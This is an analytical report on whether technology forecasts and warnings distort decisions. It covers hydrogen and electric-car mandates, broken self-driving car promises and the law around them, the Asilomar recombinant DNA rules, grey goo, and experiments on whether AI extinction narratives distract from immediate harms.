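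According to the Hydrogen Fuel Cell Partnership's *Fuel Cell Electric Vehicle Sales*, dealers sold 45 fuel-cell cars in the entire United States in 2012–2014 and 3,492 in 2015–2017. Comparing these sales with the targets is a little unfair, because of the battery option and because CARB cut the 2012–2014 target in 2008. But even half of that period's original target of 25,000 would have been 12,500 cars. By May 2026, the national total since 2012 had reached 19,055, according to the Partnership's *data and maps* (2026), less than a quarter of what California alone had planned for 2017. CARB's *Annual Hydrogen Evaluation* (2025) attributes the slow growth of the state's fuelling network, which had 61 stations that August, to high prices and low demand.

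Carmakers' promises about hydrogen clearly influenced the 2003 rule. CARB probably would have relaxed the requirement for battery cars anyway, since Anderman's figures and the court order were reason enough, but the promises changed how it did so. CARB could have given carmakers more time and let any zero-emission car count equally. Instead, it gave them a reason to work on hydrogen in the years just before batteries began to improve quickly.

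### The federal hydrogen programme

The federal government made the same bet in January 2003, when President Bush used his State of the Union address to propose $1.2 billion for hydrogen research, hoping that a baby born that day could have a first car "powered by hydrogen, and pollution-free". Of this, $720 million was new money, and a related programme on car technology, FreedomCAR, brought the total to $1.7 billion over five years (White House, 2003). According to GAO, Congress's auditing agency, the government aimed to have the technology ready by 2015 and cars available to consumers by 2020.

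Congress did fund the two programmes, and their combined spending rose from $185 million in 2003 to $335 million in 2006, according to *Hydrogen funding and programs*. The research made progress. By the programme's own account in *President's Hydrogen Fuel Initiative*, the projected cost of a mass-produced fuel cell fell from $275 per kilowatt in 2002 to $107 in 2007, against a goal of $30 by 2015. Storing the hydrogen was harder. The researchers wanted hydrogen to make up 6 percent of the storage system's weight by 2010, enough to drive 300 miles in some cars. White House budget records show that they met their yearly targets until 2005, narrowly missed in 2006, and reached 3 percent in 2007, when the target was 4.5 percent.

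A child born on the day of the speech turned 16 in January 2019 and *could* have driven one of the 2,089 fuel-cell cars Americans bought that year, if the family lived near a hydrogen station. The 2020 goal came true in the same narrow sense. If that is enough to make the forecast correct, it was a much weaker claim than it seemed.

Hydrogen research may well have displaced battery research. Melton and colleagues found that the Department of Energy's funding for plug-in cars fell by half between 1995 and 2003, while funding for hydrogen and fuel cells rose from $65 million in 2000 to $330 million in 2007. Their figures imply that plug-in cars received somewhat less than $50 million in 2006. However, the plug-in budget began to fall several years before the hydrogen budget rose sharply, so disappointment with the first electric cars probably explains part of the gap.

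In 2009 Steven Chu, the new energy secretary, told Congress that hydrogen cars were unlikely to reach the mass market within 20 years, and the Obama administration asked for less money for hydrogen. By 2013 funding was less than a third of its 2007 level.

### The fuel of the moment

Melton and colleagues examined whether this happened repeatedly. They searched the New York Times from 1980 to 2013 for articles about alternative fuels and cars, and kept the 963 relevant ones. Five coders marked each statement about a fuel's benefits or drawbacks as positive or negative. The researchers then compared the coverage with the number of prototypes that the 15 largest carmakers had shown and with the Department of Energy's funding.

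Attention moved from methanol in the late 1980s to natural gas, then battery cars, hydrogen, hybrids, biofuels and battery cars again. George H. W. Bush proposed rules that would have put 500,000 methanol vehicles on the road by 1996, George W. Bush wanted competitive cellulosic ethanol by 2012, and Obama wanted a million electric cars by 2015. The country missed all three goals, though it reached a million electric cars in 2018.

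Prototypes and government funding tended to rise and fall with press coverage, but it is hard to tell what caused what. Hydrogen prototypes peaked before newspaper articles about them did, so the press can't have started the rise in prototypes. Funding for biorefineries stayed level after reporters lost interest in biofuels. An oil shock could also interest editors, carmakers and Congress in the same fuel at once.

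The study also defines hype as rising attention and increasingly favourable coverage, whether or not the claims were justified, so it can't show that any claim was inflated. Melton and colleagues say they can't tell whether the waves of hype did more good than harm. They argue that governments hurt themselves by announcing targets with no plan for meeting them and then switching to another fuel, because researchers lose some of what they had learned with each switch. They recommend regular, independent reviews of each technology, like the expert panels California used.

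### The rule that worked

The best-known technology-forcing rule, in the Clean Air Act of 1970, is older than any of these. It required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by 90 percent a year later. Carmakers said this was impossible, and Lee Iacocca of Ford warned that the bill could stop car production.

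Catalytic converters solved much of the problem. A converter passes the exhaust over a coating of metals such as platinum, where carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Most new American cars from the 1975 model year had one. Lead ruins the coating, so EPA also had to require filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline.

Carmakers missed the original deadlines, so a strict assessment of forecasts in 1976 would have counted the law as another failure. EPA refused to postpone the deadlines in 1972, but a court sent the decision back, and in 1973 EPA allowed an extra year with weaker interim limits. Congress later delayed the full hydrocarbon standard to 1980 and the carbon monoxide standard to 1981, and loosened the limit on nitrogen oxides.

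Congress had no proof that carmakers could meet the deadline, but it did have some evidence. Inventors had been working on catalytic converters since the 1950s, so there was a known approach. There was also reason to discount the industry's pessimism. In 1964 California approved exhaust devices from independent suppliers, and carmakers then found that they could meet the state's limits sooner than they had said.

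### Why some rules work and others don't

In the 2013 ethanol case, Williams repeated a test from earlier rulings on technology-forcing standards. An agency has to identify the main steps needed to develop a device and give plausible reasons for thinking that the industry can complete them in time, but it doesn't have to prove that the device will exist. Congress isn't bound by this test, but it is a sensible way to tell whether a rule is ambitious or relies on unsupported promises. Converters would probably have passed it in 1970. Cellulosic ethanol would have had trouble, because a target of 100 million gallons within three years left hardly any time to build the plants, let alone fix problems in the first ones.

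The form of the target mattered too. The Clean Air Act limited what came out of the tailpipe and left the method to the engineers. Honda met the 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter at all, which made it difficult for other carmakers to go on saying that it couldn't be done. The ethanol law specified what the fuel had to be made from. If cellulose proved too expensive to break down, refiners couldn't meet the target with something else that cut emissions just as well. (When EPA did widen the definition to include landfill gas, production rose.)

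California's rule was written as a performance target, but only battery cars could meet a target of zero emissions in 1990, so in practice the rule allowed one technology. CARB's staff noticed that when they asked for somewhat cleaner gasoline engines, carmakers usually delivered sooner and more cheaply than the staff had estimated, while progress on a completely new kind of car was slower than predicted. The later credits for gasoline cars allowed other technologies, and carmakers planned to sell around 140,000 extremely clean gasoline cars in the 2003 model year. That reduced pollution more than a few thousand electric cars would have.

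It also helps if the law puts pressure on the company that can solve the problem. Carmakers had engineers and suppliers who could work on exhaust, while refiners could only buy cellulosic fuel or pay.

All three rules needed correcting, and some corrections went better than others. The Clean Air Act let carmakers ask for one extra year, but they had to show that they had tried in good faith and that the technology wasn't available. The ethanol waiver cut the requirement automatically and limited the harm from bad forecasts, though it took a lawsuit to make the forecasts neutral. California had no settled procedure at first. It rewrote its rule under pressure from lobbyists and judges, which may have taught carmakers that waiting was cheaper than complying. The board didn't decide until 2003 to appoint a standing panel of independent experts, with no financial ties to carmakers, to report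 before the next set of targets.

Three rules are too few to prove any of this. The Clean Air Act's requirement was also the easiest to meet, because a catalytic converter is an extra part for an existing car.

### Batteries again

In 2003, almost anyone assessing the California rule fairly would have called it a failure at getting electric cars on the road. In 2016, Melton and colleagues still listed the first wave of electric cars as a failure and described the success of the second as "limited". But the California Energy Commission (2026) reported that Californians had bought more than 2.5 million zero-emission vehicles, including plug-in hybrids, by the end of 2025. These vehicles made up 18.9 percent of new car sales in the last quarter of that year, even though a federal tax credit had just expired.

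Anderman based the estimate on dozens of visits and the prices that manufacturers were paying. But lithium-ion packs now cost less than half the $250 per kilowatt-hour that Anderman considered the lowest likely price for nickel packs.

It is unclear how much California's rule contributed to this recovery. Much of the improvement in batteries came from companies making them for phones and laptops, and later from Chinese factories and subsidies. The rule did help Tesla, which earned more credits than it needed and sold the surplus to other carmakers. In the first quarter of 2013, those sales brought in $68 million, and Tesla reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million.

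## What did the promises of self-driving cars do to investment and road law?

In October 2016, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that every new Tesla had the hardware to drive itself, and that one would travel from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 without anyone touching the controls. In April 2019, he promised more than a million driverless Tesla taxis in 2020. Neither prediction came true. Tesla opened a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and Musk has admitted that many older Teslas need a new computer to drive themselves.

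In August 2016, Ford said it would have a fully autonomous car by 2021, which would carry paying passengers first and go on sale to the public later (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). Ford's chief executive, Mark Fields, said in a video, "There will be no steering wheel, no gas pedal and no brake pedals" (quoted in eWeek, *Ford Ramps Up Silicon Valley Autonomous Car Development Effort*). The next year, General Motors (GM) told investors that it would launch fleets of driverless taxis in several dense cities in 2019 (Sage and Lienert, 2017, *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars*).

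Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, which was developing their self-driving system, in 2022. Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, started charging passengers in San Francisco that June, and GM stopped funding Cruise's taxis in December 2024.

### How good was GM's evidence?

GM's president, Dan Ammann, said the cars would be ready in 2019 if "we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*.

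California required companies testing self-driving cars there to report how often a human took over from the software. Cruise's cars averaged about 55 miles between takeovers in 2016 and about 1,250 in 2017, a 23-fold improvement. Two more years of improvement at that rate would have brought the figure to roughly 660,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every half a million miles, so Ammann's date had some numerical basis, even though a takeover isn't a crash.

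But the distance grew only about fourfold in 2018 and a little over twofold in 2019, presumably because engineers had fixed the common faults first. The figures were also unreliable, because each company decided which takeovers to count and which streets to test on. One very good year from a very low start was weak evidence that two more would follow, so the promise was inflated, though it was better founded than the promise of a million Tesla taxis.

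GM also claimed that rides would cost about $1.50 a mile at first and that this would quickly fall to $1, according to Transport Topics' *General Motors Says Self-Driving Taxi Fleets Coming in 2019*. A taxi also has to drive to its passengers. Hubbard's (2026) *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* found that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had no rider on board for 47.9 percent of its Californian miles between July and September 2026. With that share of empty miles, if a car costs $1 for every mile it drives, it costs $1.92 for every mile with a passenger.

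### Counting broken promises

In December 2026 Beating (动察Beating), which publishes on the Chinese app WeChat, released a study of 70 years of AI booms. It collected 239 public promises and predictions about AI that named a target year, the earliest from 1958. According to Huxiu's republication of the study, *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), 13 came true on time, 5 late and 17 in part, and 89 have not come true.

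Beating puts the on-time rate at about 10 percent. The 13 on-time promises are 10.5 percent of the 124 in the four groups, but only 5 percent of all 239. Beating seems to have left out the other 115, presumably because their dates hadn't arrived. This is fair, since those promises couldn't yet be judged.

Self-driving accounts for 95 of the promises, more than any other subject, and 6 of those came true. Some of the 95 must not be due yet, so the success rate among those that are due is higher than 6 percent. If about half were due, as in the whole collection, it would be about 12 percent.

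Musk made 78 of the 239 promises, mostly about driverless cars, taxis and humanoid robots, and met 5 of them on time. Counting statements also makes a repeated promise look worse than a single one. If someone says every January that the taxis will be ready by December, and is right in the sixth year, they have broken five promises and kept one, but only one project was late.

The rate also depends on how Beating chose its promises. Newspapers repeat bold dates and return to the ones that were missed. A supplier that promised a better parking sensor for 2020 and delivered it is unlikely to appear in any database. The 10 percent figure is therefore believable for famous promises about AI, but it probably understates how often engineers in general meet their dates.

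Beating's rule of thumb is that something promised in three years may take ten or more. The five late successes took between 1.8 and 3.7 times as long as promised, and the 89 failures have already taken a median of 3.7 times as long. Five successes are very few to base a rule on, but it is hard to dispute that these promises tend to run late.

### Where the money went

The self-driving companies in Beating's database raised $11.1 billion in 2021 and $1.7 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars. They raised $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

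Much of the 85 percent fall in funding for self-driving companies might have happened even without their promises and missed dates. Funding for companies selling AI to businesses fell by 86 percent after 2021, and funding for medical AI fell by 75 percent, at a time when interest rates were rising and technology shares were falling.

Most of the money in the recovery went to one company. From 2016 to 2021, Cruise raised the largest share, 23 percent. From 2024 to 2026, Waymo raised 68 percent, and the top three companies together raised 79 percent. Other survivors include Amazon's Zoox, the driverless-truck company Aurora, and China's Pony.ai. Beating found that other firms absorbed 64 percent of the self-driving companies that have left the business.

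Ford and GM acted on their own promises. According to MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car*, Ford bought an Israeli machine-learning firm, invested $75 million in the laser-sensor maker Velodyne, and planned to double its Silicon Valley staff. They were drawn by the potential revenue. GM collected about $30,000 on average for a car, and Ammann told investors that a driverless one could bring in several hundred thousand over its lifetime. Both companies also feared Google, so if they had given an honest date of 2028 or so, they would probably still have invested, but they would have spent less or started later.

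SoftBank, a Japanese investor, was more careful. In May 2018 it agreed to put $2.25 billion into Cruise but paid only $900 million up front. The rest was due when Cruise's cars were ready for commercial use, so SoftBank could invest without assuming that would happen in 2019.

Cruise lost more than $10 billion in total. Beating argues that the losses showed the whole industry which companies could do the job. This is a familiar argument for productive bubbles, and it has some merit. Beating also found that 29 percent of the founders of Chinese robotics companies came from firms in the previous AI boom, mainly self-driving firms. Beating traces these founders to China's own industry, so the finding is not evidence that Cruise's losses paid for their training.

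### Did anything else lose out?

The clearest loss to other research was staff. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from a robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon, and five years later it handed its self-driving unit to Aurora. The centre had also worked on machines for farms and mines. Some of that work must have suffered, but nobody can say what it would have produced.

The more common worry is about public transport, and the best-known case is Nashville. In May 2018, 64 percent of voters there rejected a $5.4 billion plan for light rail and buses, after some opponents argued that driverless cars would make trains obsolete. Opponents also attacked the cost and the taxes, and the margin was so wide that the argument about driverless cars is unlikely to have decided the vote. In November 2024 Nashville approved a cheaper plan, mainly for buses, pavements and traffic signals. Driverless taxis were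 much closer by then, so if they had stopped the first plan, one would expect voters to have rejected the second as well.

Planners seem to have been slow to believe the promises. In the mid-2010s, Erick Guerra of the University of Pennsylvania read the long-range transport plans of the largest American metropolitan areas and found almost no mention of self-driving cars. Officials knew about the technology but didn't know what to do with such an uncertain forecast. This makes it hard to argue that the promises displaced public transport on a large scale, though it doesn't rule out local cuts, such as a cancelled bus route.

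### The exemptions nobody could have used

In the United States, federal standards govern how a car is built, and states decide who or what may drive it. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so a company can fit self-driving software to an ordinary car without federal approval. Waymo's taxis have mostly been cars of this kind, with a steering wheel and pedals. A car without these, like the one Ford planned, breaks standards written for human drivers and needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can normally exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per company.

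*GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel* (Korosec, 2018) reported that GM asked for an exemption in January 2018. GM never got it. The House of Representatives had already passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, which would have raised the limit on exempt cars to 25,000 per company in the first year and 100,000 by the third. The bill would also have stopped states from setting their own standards for how driverless cars are designed or perform.

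The bill died in the Senate. Some senators thought its safety provisions were too weak, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A July 2023 news report, reposted on Techyes, described a deadlock of more than six years, with Congress still arguing over the number of vehicles and the powers of the states.

The promises probably did shape the bill, because allowing 100,000 cars without steering wheels made sense only if someone was about to build them. But the bill's failure did carmakers little harm. Around 2020, which would have been its third year, no company had such a car ready to carry the public in large numbers, and Waymo didn't need an exemption. The bill's restriction on state law would have mattered much more.

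### What the states did

Arizona was the most welcoming state. In August 2015 Governor Doug Ducey, who had signed Theranos's bill that spring, ordered state agencies to support tests of self-driving cars. Uber moved its cars there at the end of 2016, after California revoked their registrations because Uber was testing them without a permit. Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death in Tempe. Federal investigators blamed the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, as well as Uber's poor safety practices and the state's weak oversight.

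Arizona loosened its rules partly because of what companies promised and partly to attract jobs. The policy also helped the company that eventually succeeded, Waymo, which opened the first fully driverless taxi service for the American public in the Phoenix area in 2020.

California required permits for self-driving cars. In July 2023 Cruise ran newspaper advertisements with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The next month the state's Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had complained that the cars got in the way of fire engines.

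On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had withheld the video of the dragging, which Cruise disputed.

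Since 2021 NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Cruise's first reports on the crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in 2024, and Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Cruise's downfall therefore came from a false account of a crash, not from a promise about when self-driving cars would arrive. Waymo kept its permits throughout.

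If the 2017 bill had passed, Cruise might have argued in court that California was judging how the company's cars performed, which the state no longer had the power to do. Nobody knows whether that argument would have worked, but state officials would have had to worry about it.

In 2017, Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless cars. It now has a law with statewide safety guidelines (ABC13 Houston, *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). A Waymo had tried to drive the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane in March 2026. The rules for trucks are also changing. Thirty-five states allow some testing or use of driverless trucks, according to Congressman Fong's office (*Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*). *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness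 and lawsuits.

### The law and the taxis in December 2026

On 30 July 2026 NHTSA gave Zoox permission to charge for rides in a car with no steering wheel, once state and local officials agree. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (Funk, 2026) reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years. Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026) calls the approval the first commercial exemption for a driverless car. Nuro had received an exemption in 2020, but for a small delivery vehicle that carried no people.

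NHTSA is also proposing to remove requirements that make no sense without a driver. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) lists proposals on windscreen wipers, gear displays, tyre labels and brake pedals. A car with no brake pedal would still have to stop within the same distance, but none of these proposals would test whether the software brakes at the right moment. In July 2026, NHTSA was still working on requirements for how driverless cars behave in traffic, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

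Congress has still not passed a law on the safety of driverless cars. A new SELF DRIVE Act passed a House subcommittee 12 to 11 in February 2026, and Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that its Democratic co-sponsor, Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it. The argument about state powers had returned. Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, objected that a draft of the bill required less crash reporting than NHTSA already does. The reports NHTSA already requires helped prompt an investigation in May into crashes by cars from another company, Avride.

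A House committee approved separate federal rules for driverless trucks in May, as part of a large transport bill. In September Congress put off the larger decision by extending the existing transport law to 11 December, according to APTA's *Congress Passes CR and Surface Transportation Authorization Extension* (2026).

Driverless taxis are now in service. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reported that Waymo operated in 14 cities. Hubbard counted 1.53 million Waymo rides in California in September. Waymo reported 201 collisions there that quarter, or 6 per million miles, counting even the most minor contact. Its remote staff helped a car about once every 200 miles, so the service still needs people, though far fewer than one per car. In China, Pony.ai runs driverless taxis in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shanghai.

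### False or early?

Ford never built the car it had promised within five years. Its forecast was also too optimistic about the technology, since Zoox got permission for a similar car almost ten years after Ford's promise. GM promised self-driving taxis in several cities within two years, but it took about seven years before Waymo had them. Musk made a claim about the present, that every new Tesla already had the hardware, and it was wrong for many of those cars.

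Suppose a city had passed a law in 2017 to close its night buses in 2021, when driverless taxis were promised to replace them. Without the taxis, riders in 2021 would be left waiting whether the promise was false or just early, but the council's next step would depend on which it was. If the promise was false, the council should repeal the law. If it was early, the council could keep the plan but stop the buses only once the taxis had covered the same streets at the same fare for a year, instead of on a fixed date.

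For years, a promise made too early looks the same as a false one. Late 2023 would have been a poor time to stop writing rules for driverless cars, although a legislator could reasonably have decided, with Argo closed and Cruise suspended, that they needed no more attention.

SoftBank's contract with Cruise tied the second payment to an event instead of a year. NHTSA's exemptions similarly require a company to show that its car is at least as safe as one that meets the standards, however long the car takes to build. The new SELF DRIVE Act does set a fixed date, September 2027, but it is for federal safety standards, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. Regulators may well miss that deadline, but meeting it doesn't require a new invention.

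## Do exaggerated dangers and misplaced doubts distort decisions too?

Warnings about a technology and claims that it will never work can both go further than the evidence. Exaggerated warnings can produce needless rules, and exaggerated doubts can delay or prevent a discovery.

### The scare over recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to know whether the virus's DNA would then reproduce inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After Mertz described the plan at a workshop, the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg agreed not to put the virus's genes into bacteria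 for the time being.

In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species didn't already have. The other linked genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that everyone complied.

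Seven months later, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume work under strict rules. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) proposed matching the precautions to the estimated risk. For low-risk experiments, researchers had to stop sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, keep outsiders out of the laboratory, and use a safety cabinet for anything likely to produce a mist. High-risk experiments required airlocks and showers. NIH issued similar guidelines in 1976 and banned some experiments. It paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the rules by withholding grants.

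NIH had included a procedure for amending the guidelines, and used it. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, the December 1978 revision shifted the burden of proof to those who wanted special precautions. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* notes that by 1982 laboratory work with recombinant DNA had proved generally safe. By 1995 most such experiments were unregulated, and good high schools were teaching them.

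The low-risk rules added little burden. Before the scare, Fredrickson writes, researchers handled viruses on open benches and drew up cultures by mouth, with only a cotton plug to protect them. The stricter rules slowed some people down. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's team at Harvard needed a maximum-security laboratory to clone the human insulin gene, so they flew to a British government site at Porton Down, where they ended up with the rat gene by mistake. But Genentech, a new Californian company, built the human gene from chemicals, a method the strictest rules didn't cover, and announced that September that its bacteria were making human insulin. Patients therefore probably lost little from Gilbert's setback, though scientists studying tumour viruses may have lost more from the rules.

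The burdens extended beyond laboratory work. Fredrickson describes five years of hearings, town meetings and lawsuits. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that regulators still applied stricter rules to plants with one precise genetic change than to conventionally bred plants with many unknown changes. They also thought that scientists' early caution had helped to prevent a restrictive national law. Both had organised the Asilomar meeting, so they had a reason to think well of it, but members of Congress did draft such laws.

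Berg and Singer report that scientists have since done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. This is good evidence that the danger was small, although the early experiments show less than the later ones because researchers did them under containment. But nobody had this evidence in 1974. Scientists then had a virus that caused tumours in hamsters, a plan to put its genes into a gut bacterium, and almost no data on what would happen next. That was enough to support pausing the work to check whether it was dangerous, but not to support the certainty of some scientists and officials that it was courting disaster. The pause and the first guidelines look reasonable, but the special rules for plants are much harder to defend because they outlasted the uncertainty.

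### Grey goo

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If they got out of control, they might consume everything on the planet and turn it into "grey goo". Nobody had built such a machine, but the fear spread after the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote about it in Wired in 2000 and Michael Crichton published a thriller about swarming nanomachines in 2002. In the spring of 2003, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried too.

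That June the British government asked for an independent study. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported in *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) that they had found no evidence that anyone would develop self-replicating nanomachines in the foreseeable future. The industrial representatives they spoke to hadn't raised the subject.

The two academies were more concerned about loose nanoparticles, which companies were already putting in some cosmetics. Some of these particles were probably more toxic, weight for weight, than larger particles of the same chemical, and the shape of carbon nanotubes might make them harmful in the way asbestos is. The academies wanted factories to treat such particles as hazardous waste, and they wanted a ban on releasing them to clean up groundwater. They also asked for a centre to research the risks, with funding of £5 million to £6 million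 a year for ten years. The government agreed that the research mattered but didn't fund the centre.

There is little sign that fear of grey goo caused that by diverting money or attention from nanoparticles. In the academies' survey, only 29 percent of people in Britain had heard of nanotechnology. Of the 19 percent who could say what it was, 68 percent expected it to make life better and 4 percent worse. If anything, the scare may have helped. The timing suggests that it was one reason the government commissioned the study, which drew attention to a danger with some evidence behind it.

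### Nordmann's "if and then"

Philosophers debated whether nanotechnology would let people live for ever or connect their minds to machines. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that these debates usually began with a possibility and then treated it as fact. For example, someone says that if we ever conquered ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. A few sentences later, they drop the "if" and treat anyone who doubts the research as an accomplice to murder. They conclude that we must act now, although nobody has shown that the technology is coming.

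Nordmann's complaint applies to both enthusiasts and alarmed critics, because both help make the imagined future seem real. He also called ethical concern "a scarce resource" and argued that people who devote it to incredible futures neglect what is happening now. He cited climate change as an example of the right approach, because people made sure the warming trend was real before discussing how to stop it.

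Nordmann explains well how this bad argument works, but he was less reliable at judging what was incredible. One of his examples was a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words using brain signals. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the workshop's draft minutes, a similar rate of progress might bring them close to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann saw no trend leading there. In 2023 two American teams reported implants that produced 62 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation. He was right that this is not the same as reading thoughts, since the implants decode attempts to speak, but the workshop's date was not far out.

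Nordmann was equally dismissive of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that the possibility of intelligent machines by 2050 was worth considering. Nordmann was correct that "we can't rule it out" is not evidence that something will happen, but that didn't justify dismissing this possibility, which was worth some thought in 2007.

### When critics believe the brochure

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype it attacks. The critic accepts the seller's claims about what the product can do, then warns of the harm it would do.

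*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) shows how an exaggerated danger could lead to a bad law. Some companies sell software that supposedly reads people's emotions from their faces. Senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use it to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. A legislator who shares that worry might ban the software at protests. But if the software doesn't work, it will also lead employers to reject good applicants and mislead detectives, and a ban at protests wouldn't prevent either. Worse, the ban would suggest that the government thinks the software works, since protesters would otherwise not need protection from its accuracy. A legislator who first asked whether the software worked would write a broader rule. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to this by banning most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, partly because of doubts about the science.

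Vinsel has also complained that scholars who denounce technology's harms tend to study the newest hyped product, which hardly anyone uses yet, instead of one that is hurting people now. NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises his argument, which is close to Nordmann's.

Criti-hype is a useful term for a real mistake, but it is easy to misuse. A critic who says a product will be dangerous when it improves doesn't necessarily believe its marketing. To call the criticism criti-hype, one has to show that the critic fears an ability the evidence doesn't support.

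### Does talk of extinction crowd out other worries?

The scarcity argument came back in 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Nature published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) goes further and argues that the industry's leaders cultivate the alarm.

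*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument into steps. Talk of extinction supposedly has effects such as more hype, more investment and more prominence for technology executives, which supposedly draw attention away from present harms. Each step needs evidence. Investment did rise, but the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. Executives who lobby for self-regulation could well distract lawmakers, but they could do that without mentioning extinction.

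Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this on the public in three online experiments in 2024. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced the samples by gender and political leaning. Nobody took part twice.

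Hoes and Gilardi assigned some people to read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large the impact would be. Only the third study included all three ratings.

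The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses at once.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
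| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

If the headlines distracted people, the ratings of immediate harm should have fallen, but only one of the seven did. It fell by 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual standard of significance after adjustment, and the third study didn't reproduce the fall. The third study's unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies that any fall there was at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be due to chance. The paper's title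 is worded a little more firmly than its results justify, but any distraction of this kind must be small.

In the third study, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, tested campaign messages and likewise found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

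None of this shows whether warnings about extinction take lawmakers' time away from other harms. Someone filling in a questionnaire can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased software, but a committee with ten hearings a year can't add one on extinction without dropping something or working longer. Space on a newspaper's front page is limited too. The experiment didn't test this trade-off, because the control group read nothing instead of headlines about bias. Reading five headlines once may also have a quite different effect from three years of coverage.

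*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to funding or regulators' attention. Researchers could investigate this by counting the hearings, staff and grants devoted to each kind of risk before and after the 2023 statement. Even then, the statement's effects would be hard to separate from ChatGPT's, and total resources might have grown enough to cover both kinds of risk.

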